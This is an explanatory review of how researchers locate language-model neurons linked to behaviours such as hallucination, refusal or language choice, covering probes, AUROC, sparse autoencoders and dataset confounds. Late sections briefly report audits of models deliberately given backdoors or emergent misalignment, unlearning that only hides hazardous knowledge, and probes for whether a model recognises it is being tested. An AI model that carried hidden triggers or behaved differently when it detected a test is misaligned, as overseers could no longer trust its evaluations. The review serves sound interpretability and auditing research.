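# Locating neurons linked to specific behaviours in language models: activation-based methods and their limits

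## What a neuron is and what it means to link one to a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, based on the text so far. Software then picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The computation passes through hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, each of which produces a single number at every step. Anyone with a model's weights can record those numbers or overwrite them while the model runs.

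Since 2017, researchers have used such recordings to look for neurons linked to behaviours like giving a false answer, writing in French or refusing a dangerous request. In a typical study, they collect texts in which the model shows the behaviour and texts in which it does not, compare the neurons' activity on the two sets, and select the few neurons whose activity differs most. They then alter the activity of those neurons to see whether the behaviour changes. If the method works, it could be used to flag false answers before they reach the user, or to weaken an unwanted behaviour without retraining the model.

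### From text to the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and keeps one such running vector for every position in the text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write the step that one layer performs on the vector h as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

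new h = h + attention(h) + MLP(h + attention(h))

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which contains the neurons, then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

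Developers train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next token on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues documents but does not reliably answer requests. They then train it on instructions paired with good answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model, and often add a round of training on people's preferences between answers. A neuron may already have its role in the base model or acquire it in later training.

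### Inside the feed-forward block

Most recent models use a gated feed-forward block. It multiplies its input x by two matrices, passes one of the two results through a fixed curve called the activation function (act), and multiplies the results entry by entry (⊙). A third matrix brings the product back to the size of the residual stream:

z = act(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

h = W_down z

Each entry of z belongs to one neuron. Neuron j has a gate vector g_j and an up vector u_j, which are the j-th rows of the first two matrices, and a write vector w_j, which is the j-th column of the third. Written out neuron by neuron, the same computation is:

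z_j = act(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m

Neuron j adds its activation z_j times its write vector w_j to the residual stream. The activation changes from token to token, but the write vector is fixed after training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because the context determines the strength and sign of its contribution along a fixed direction. A neuron with a large activation may still contribute little if its write vector is short.

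In most current work, including *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), "neuron" means a hidden unit of the feed-forward block that outputs a single number. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* that some authors use the word for any single dimension of a token's representation.

The activation can be negative. Swish, a common activation function, is a / (1 + e^(−a)). It is close to a for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, with a shallow dip below zero in between. If the gate input is 2 and the up input is −3, the activation is Swish(2) × (−3) = 1.76 × (−3), or about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its write vector. If both inputs are negative, say −2 and −3, the activation is positive, about +0.7. Older ungated models such as BERT have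 only one input matrix, and their activations barely go below zero.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show how much this can matter for one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's write vector points towards the word "again". Based on the weights alone, they expected mostly positive activations. But on about 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of the activations combined a positive gate input with a negative up input, which gives a negative activation. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" appeared when both inputs were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. In these cases "again" was often the right next word, as after "once". When both inputs were positive, the activation was positive too, but the strongest examples followed no visible pattern. A list of the neuron's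 highest activations would therefore have missed the cases where its behaviour was easiest to interpret.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" when its activation is negative. It does this on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not include the name.

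### How many there are

Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in total. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, selected 9 of these (about 0.026 per thousand) as predictors of false answers to trivia questions. In the same model, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, selected about 35 (0.10 per thousand). Larger models have more neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count roughly 352,000 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version.

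Researchers use "sparse" to describe sets of neurons of very different sizes. Chen and colleagues identified 20,000 safety neurons, or 5.7% of the neurons in the smaller LLaMA-2. That percentage is about two thousand times higher than the one for the nine neurons in Gemma.

The number of neurons also creates a statistical problem. Gao and colleagues trained their detector on answers to 2,000 questions. If a researcher tests 348,160 neurons one at a time and accepts any whose link to the label would arise by chance one time in a thousand, about 350 will pass even if none is related to the behaviour. Researchers therefore have to test the selected neurons on examples not used to select them.

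### Probes and AUROC

To link neurons to a behaviour, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity. The simplest probe applies a threshold to one neuron, predicting, for example, that an answer is false if the neuron's activation is above the threshold and true otherwise. With several neurons, researchers commonly use logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The probe is separate from the model and does not affect what the model writes.

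A standard measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a randomly drawn positive example above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector of false answers gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two true answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cavus and colleagues' probe on nine Gemma neurons reached 0.811.

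The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore chose it when they applied probes trained on instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, because activations often change in size between the two, making a fixed threshold unreliable. If the behaviour is rare, a probe with a good AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

### Three different claims

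A study that links a set of neurons to a behaviour may be making any of three claims.

The detection claim is that the activations of the selected neurons predict the behaviour, which a probe can test on fresh examples. The control claim is that changing those activations changes the behaviour. To test this, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting the activations to zero or doubling them, and compare the result with that of making the same change to randomly chosen neurons. The localisation claim is that the behaviour depends on these particular neurons and that others could not take their place.

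Neurons can predict a behaviour without controlling it. For example, a hypothetical model answers questions about people and is wrong far more often about obscure people than famous ones. Six of its neurons respond to rare surnames, and their activations predict false answers with an AUROC of 0.85 because rare surnames and false answers tend to occur together. When a researcher sets all six to zero, the model gives the same false answers, because it never learned the facts and the later layers don't use the surname signal to determine the answer. The neurons' activations could still be used to flag answers that are likely to be false.

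In a second invented model, forty neurons become active when the reply is in French. Their activations rise and fall almost together, and each write vector pushes towards French words. A selection method designed to return short lists picks five of the forty, because the other thirty-five would barely improve the prediction. The five predict French replies almost perfectly, and setting them to zero cuts the share of French replies from 95% to 70%, while zeroing five random neurons has no effect. The detection and control claims therefore both hold. When the researcher repeats the selection on a slightly different sample of texts, the method returns another five of the forty, with the same accuracy and the same effect. The localisation claim about the first five is false, because they are only part of a larger group.

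Cavus and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about real neurons. Their probes detected false answers, and suppressing the selected neurons had a small but statistically significant effect. However, these neurons had close substitutes elsewhere in the model.

A neuron can also control a behaviour without detecting it. If its output barely varies, it cannot predict anything, but zeroing it may damage the model's grammar and, with it, almost any behaviour a researcher measures. The kind of link needed depends on the use. A monitor that flags risky answers needs only detection, while removing a capability by deleting neurons requires localisation, because any substitutes left in place could sustain the capability.

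### From the sentiment neuron to H-neurons

A well-known starting point for this work is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017). They trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all the units. Fixing the unit's value at +1 or −1 made the network write mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) moved to a transformer, BERT, which fills in blanks, and picked out about four neurons per fact by estimating each neuron's effect on the answer. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the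 right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found "skill neurons" in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, whose activations predicted the labels of tasks such as sentiment analysis. Adding noise to them hurt performance much more than adding noise to random neurons. In 2024, Tang and colleagues selected about 1% of neurons as specific to one or two languages. When they switched off the Chinese ones in the largest LLaMA-2, GPT-4's average grade for its Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, against 4.18 after switching off random neurons. The same year, Chen and colleagues copied the activations of "safety neurons" from a safety-trained model into its less safe predecessor and recovered over 90% of the safety gain. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues described H-neurons, which a sparse probe selects as predictors of hallucinated (false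 but plausible) answers. They reported that these make up less than 0.1% of a model's neurons and already predict hallucination in base models, and that amplifying them generally made models more compliant with false premises and harmful requests.

Each of these studies offers some evidence for control as well as detection. But the names "knowledge neuron" and "safety neuron" also suggest that the knowledge or the safety is located in those neurons, which neither a good prediction nor a successful intervention establishes.

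### Neurons with more than one job

A selected neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In a well-known example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Zeroing that neuron to change how the model handles cats could also change how it handles cars.

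The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three concepts with the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which form arrows 120 degrees apart. A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the current pair by that concept's pair, entry by entry, and adding the results. The total is 1 if only that concept is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is. If two concepts are present, each scores only 0.5, and if all three are present, each scores 0, so the scheme works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, showed that training can produce superposition when the useful features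 are sparse in the data. Neither neuron in the example stands for a single concept, since the second is positive for one concept and negative for another, and the first is active for all three.

Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are in current language models. Tigges and colleagues note that the number depends partly on what counts as a single concept.

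## Choosing between single neurons, learned features and directions

Researchers looking for the source of a behaviour inside a model can study single neurons, directions in the residual stream, or features that a second network learns from the model's activations. These units differ in how much training and labelling they require, and in how precisely they can locate the source.

### Directions in the residual stream

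A direction is a fixed vector v with as many entries as the residual stream. Its strength at a given token is the dot product v · h, which a researcher gets by multiplying v and the residual stream h entry by entry and adding up the results. One simple way to find a direction for a behaviour is to average the residual stream over texts that show it, do the same for texts that do not, and subtract:

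v = mean of h with the behaviour − mean of h without it

The weights of a logistic-regression probe on the residual stream also form a direction. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, information about a concept behaves roughly like such a direction in many experiments, so adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the concept and removing it weakens the concept. Researchers call a vector used this way a steering vector.

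Finding a direction takes little computation, but it requires labelled examples for every new behaviour. It also reveals little about which neurons are involved. The residual stream is a running sum, so the strength of a direction is a sum too (leaving out rescaling):

v · h = z_1 (v · w_1) + z_2 (v · w_2) + … + contributions from attention and from the token itself

A probe on the residual stream measures a sum of contributions from all the neurons in earlier layers. A total of 10 may come from one neuron that contributes 10 or from a thousand neurons that contribute 0.01 each, and the probe would work equally well in both cases.

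### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It converts a list of activations x into a list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, define the two steps like this:

f_i = ReLU(W_e (x − b) + c)_i

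x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrix W_e, the vectors b and c, and d_i, the direction of feature i. It minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the sum of the feature activations. The penalty discourages using many features at once.

The two neurons from the previous section represent three concepts with the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE could learn these pairs as its three feature directions and also use them as the rows of W_e, with b and c at zero. When only the second concept is present, the features score −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so only one feature is active, although both neurons are. When the first two concepts are both present, the neurons' activations sum to (0.5, 0.87). The first two features then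 score 0.5 each, and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the correct values.

Real SAEs make reconstruction errors too. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time. Next-token prediction usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that it is hard to convert worse prediction into an equivalent reduction in training compute, and that SAEs could be useful anyway.

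Training an SAE requires no labels but a great deal of data. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Researchers must then work out what the features represent, and they still need labelled examples to find which ones are linked to a particular behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from breaking models down completely into understandable components to research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

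### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Single neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training. Researchers turned to units that take more work to find because most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored that model's neurons for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. According to Cammarata, this score meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. The same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write and test descriptions of neurons. Even by their most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

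Bricken and colleagues showed that a neuron can come to respond to several unrelated kinds of text even without superposition, which was the leading explanation for such neurons. They imagined four equally common types of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and gives the correct token a probability of ⅓ on the other types, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the correct token always gets a probability of ½, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that responds to both A and B, however unrelated they may be.

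A neuron that looks easy to interpret can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, drawn from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They read the ten sentences from each collection that activated each unit most strongly. For unit 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in September 1940, and those in the novels described people pulling things out of briefcases and coat pockets. A researcher who had looked at only one collection would have formed a confident but probably wrong description of the unit.

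Unit 221 was typical of the units that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each group of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a unit most strongly or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 units, compared with 14% of the random groups. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

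Their explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of the space of sentence vectors, and that nearby sentences in that space tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along an axis will therefore often share a topic, even if the axis has nothing to do with that topic. Some links between units and words were stable, however. In any one collection, a common word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose for 23% to 30% of the pairings of a unit with a word. For 1.9% of the pairings, this held in all four collections, far more than chance would produce.

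These units were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence, not hidden units of a feed-forward block. Both annotators also found a pattern for 82% of the randomly chosen directions they examined in the same space. Inspecting a unit on a single kind of text can therefore mislead, whether the unit is a neuron or a direction. For example, "hallucination neurons" selected using only trivia questions may instead reflect how the model handles trivia.

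### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function and about 7% had two related functions. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Selecting neurons by their average activation can miss relevant ones unless positive and negative activations are averaged separately. A neuron that outputs +5 on half of the French texts and −5 on the other half averages zero, so it would look unrelated to French.

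Cammarata stresses that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and more weakly to text about other voyages and the steam engines of the period, so it could be counted as having one function or three, depending on the cutoff. The count also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages are treated as one thing. Some neurons appeared to have extra functions because the tool used to inspect them looked only at the preceding text. For example, the tool missed that the Titanic neuron often fired when the next word was going to be "boat".

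According to Cammarata, many of the odd combinations developed gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The examples that activate it most strongly at the end of training might look arbitrary, although each step was a small extension of the one before.

Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, followed up in November by measuring neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

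They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The judge could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and replacing an ablated neuron's activations with these estimates recovered 73% of the repairable damage. Finally, text written from a description alone could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

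The 95% is less impressive for someone studying one behaviour, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random text. A search for hallucination neurons needs to tell false answers from true answers to the same kind of question, which is much harder. The descriptions were also most accurate for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends most on these activations, but they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

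testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, took up the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues had raised and asked which texts the Goodfire results rest on. The post proposes checking the neurons on unusual inputs: gibberish, rare tokens that trigger strange outputs, system prompts, malicious requests, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair demand, because researchers often want to find a behaviour's source so that they can predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tested.

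Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel doesn't count as contributing two concepts, since it writes the same name both times. The low ratings of 2023 mostly concerned what makes neurons fire, so a neuron can rate poorly there and still have a consistent output. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

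Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, doubts that single neurons are enough. Replying to Cammarata's essay before the technical paper appeared, Heimersheim agreed that many neurons may have a single meaning that earlier work missed. But models seem to carry out more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, and Heimersheim sees no way to do that with single-purpose neurons alone. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may also suggest a plausible but incomplete account of what it does. Some of Cammarata's evidence against superposition came from layers retrained with as few as ten neurons. Heimersheim would not have expected superposition there, because it works well only with large numbers of neurons.

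Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to hold extra features in superposition because it has the greater need for compression. Linsefors doesn't expect the same of the neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If this is right, a direction in the residual stream will usually be harder to separate from its neighbours than a neuron is.

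### How many neurons a model uses at once

A neuron may have a clear function and still be one of thousands active on every token. Tigges and colleagues measured this in a mixture-of-experts model, where most feed-forward neurons belong to separate groups called experts. A small component called the router selects a few experts for each token, and one shared expert always runs. At every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the selected experts and zeroed the other 92.2%, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for instance, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%.

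The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the experiment does not identify a fixed 7.8% of neurons that would be enough for every prediction. It does suggest that a researcher can ignore most weak activations when explaining a single prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

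All of the Goodfire sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It reversed the question by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model has to keep at each token to stay within that limit. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

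| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. Once its neurons count as well, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A fairer procedure, which ranks all the active neurons together, needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. The model is still sparse on this measure, though less so than the headline number suggests.

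Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can also look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sent only numerals to one expert, every neuron in it would appear to specialise in numerals, including any that would have fired on ordinary words. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting of the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and the result may not carry over.

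Neither set of measurements gives the number of neurons behind a particular behaviour. The loss reflects everything that goes into predicting the next token, including spelling, grammar and topic. A single behaviour, such as refusing a request or answering in French, may require far fewer neurons than the 286,000 in the largest Gemma 3. The larger counts do matter when judging a very short list, because a set of nine or 35 neurons leaves out nearly all the others active at the same moment, and those may carry the same information or have the same effect.

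### How neurons compare with trained tools

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the output of a tool called the J-lens for their write vectors. This required no new training or labelled examples, but it did rely on descriptions produced beforehand.

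The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore a reasonable choice when no labels exist. A researcher who already has a few thousand labelled answers will usually get a better detector by training a classifier, and would need another reason to select individual neurons, such as to show what the detector responds to.

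Shone and Dunlap steered a model by adding a neuron's write vector to the residual stream, and found that this changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Adding c times the write vector at the neuron's own layer has the same effect as raising the neuron's activation by c, so this is evidence for a control claim. But matching trained methods is a fairly low bar. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs, probes, steering vectors and other techniques on two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning.

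Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, using models that researchers had deliberately given an unwanted behaviour. Some had a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had mostly reused functions the neurons already had from their original training. This makes the new behaviour easier to recognise but harder to remove, since deleting the neurons would probably remove the older function too.

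In tests on public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can therefore stop giving the right answers while the information remains in its weights. Similarly, a researcher who zeroes a few neurons could see a behaviour disappear even though the information behind it is still in the model.

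### From a readable neuron to a located behaviour

If most neurons have one main function, a researcher can at least find out what a selected neuron responds to. In the invented example of six neurons that predict false answers, a good description would show that they respond to rare surnames. The researcher would then know to test them on false answers about famous people before calling them hallucination neurons. A probe on the residual stream doesn't provide this information, because its weights mix the contributions of many neurons.

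But a behaviour can depend on many neurons even if each one is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found this for facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Suppose that "John" leads the next-best answer by 3 logits, and that forty neurons, which represent clear concepts such as "apostle" or "Gospel", each contribute 0.2 to that lead. If the effects add up, removing five of these neurons lowers the lead to 2, and the model still answers "John". Removing any sixteen of the forty would change the answer.

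Conversely, pushing a single neuron can change a behaviour that does not depend on it. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large. Each added a vector up to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer, whereas a neuron normally supplies only one of many thousands of contributions. The study used a single prompt, and another model labelled the replies without human checks. Even so, tens of thousands of these pushes changed the model's answer about its identity, so one successful push gives no grounds for saying that the model's identity is located in that neuron.

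## Collecting contrasting examples and scoring neurons by when they fire

Researchers look for neurons linked to a behaviour by scoring each neuron on how well its activity separates texts that show the behaviour from texts that do not. Computing the scores takes little computation, but choosing the texts is harder, because any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or length, also raises the scores of neurons that respond to it.

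### Labels, balance and token positions

The labels should describe what the model under study did. One model may correctly answer a question that another gets wrong, so a researcher looking for neurons linked to false answers has to collect and check that model's own answers. In their search for H-neurons, Gao and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered consistently. When looking for neurons linked to a particular language, researchers usually take the label from the text and record activations while the model reads it. A neuron that is active when the model reads French may have no effect on whether it writes French, so researchers need to test that effect separately.

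The two sets of examples should be about the same size. If 90% of a model's answers are true, a rule that labels every answer true is 90% accurate without using any neuron's activations. With equal numbers of true and false answers, the same rule scores 50%.

A text of 200 tokens gives 200 activations per neuron, and the researcher must choose which to use. Averaging can hide a brief signal. For example, an activation of 8 at one token and 0 at the other 199 averages 0.04. Taking the maximum keeps the signal but favours long texts, which give a neuron more chances to reach a high value. Many researchers use only the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Others use the tokens of the answer, but activations there can reflect behaviour that has already begun. A neuron that responds to the word "sorry" will look like a refusal neuron if the recording includes tokens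 after the model has written "sorry".

### Matching topic, length and format

Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons linked to refusal and collects 100 requests that a model refused and 100 that it answered. Ninety of the refused requests are about chemistry, but only ten of the answered ones are. One neuron responds to chemistry, with an activation of 4 on every chemistry request and 0 on the rest. Another tracks refusal imperfectly, with an activation of 2.5 on 70% of refused requests, whatever their topic, and 0 on all other requests.

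| Neuron | Difference in mean activation, unmatched | Accuracy, unmatched | Difference in mean activation, matched | Accuracy, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 3.2 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Refusal | 1.75 | 85% | 1.75 | 85% |

On the unmatched sets, the chemistry neuron scores higher on both measures. In the matched sets, half the requests in each set are about chemistry, and the neuron's advantage disappears. To match the sets, the researcher needs chemistry requests that the model answers, such as balancing an equation, and requests about other subjects that it refuses, such as picking a lock.

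Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the effect of such a mismatch. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one group. For each concept they computed a steering vector, the mean activation on the concept's examples minus the average over all the concepts. With the skewed set, the vectors pointed largely along the topic direction (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2. Subtracting the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. These vectors are directions in the residual stream, but a neuron's difference in means is computed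 by the same subtraction, so it is open to the same error.

Format can be just as misleading. Probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested usually rely on a comparison between benchmark questions and casual requests from ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes can reach nearly 100% accuracy on this comparison from format alone. To stop format from predicting the label, the experiment used four groups of text: tests in benchmark format, tests in casual format, and ordinary requests in each format. It also matched the distribution of text lengths and removed giveaways such as "Answer:" fields.

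Researchers sometimes try to correct for format afterwards by estimating how much of each activation it explains and subtracting that part. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends this as a standard check but warns that it may also remove real signal. If every refused request is in one format and every answered request is in another, no calculation can separate the effect of format from the effect of refusal. The paper also suggests testing how well a probe predicts which dataset a text came from. If the probe predicts the dataset as well as it predicts the behaviour, it may only be detecting the dataset.

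### Difference in means and threshold accuracy

The simplest score is the difference in means from the previous section, computed for each neuron's activation instead of the residual stream. This score tends to be higher for neurons with large activations. A neuron that averages 10 on one set and 9 on the other, with a standard deviation of 5, scores 1, although the two sets overlap almost completely. A neuron that averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 0.4, although it separates the sets almost perfectly. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.2 for the first neuron and 4 for the second.

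Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of scale in their search for skill neurons by measuring how accurately a threshold on one neuron predicts the label. They placed a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, before each text and adjusted them until RoBERTa could do the task, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They then recorded each neuron's activation at the positions of the soft prompts and computed:

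baseline_j = mean activation of neuron j over the training examples

Acc_j = share of development examples on which "activation above baseline_j" matches a positive label

Pred_j = the larger of Acc_j and 1 − Acc_j

The last step accounts for neurons whose activation falls when the label is positive. A neuron with an accuracy of 12% becomes 88% accurate once its prediction is reversed. Wang and colleagues took each neuron's accuracy at the best soft-prompt position, averaged it over five separately trained sets of prompts, and ranked the neurons by that average.

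On a set of film-review sentences, the best neuron predicted the sentiment with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its soft prompts. In a three-way classification of tweets, a small classifier using the best neurons reached only 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the model. Among tens of thousands of neurons, a few will do well by luck, but the best neuron in a randomly initialised model reached only 52.8% on the film reviews, so luck explains little of that result. With random soft prompts and the real model, the best neuron reached 78.1%, which suggests that the neurons already carried much of the information before any adjustment for the task.

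The choice of token positions mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues used the average or maximum activation over the ordinary text instead, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons. They also tested whether the neurons only tracked the label words the model had to produce. When they replaced these with random words, the ranking of neurons stayed largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

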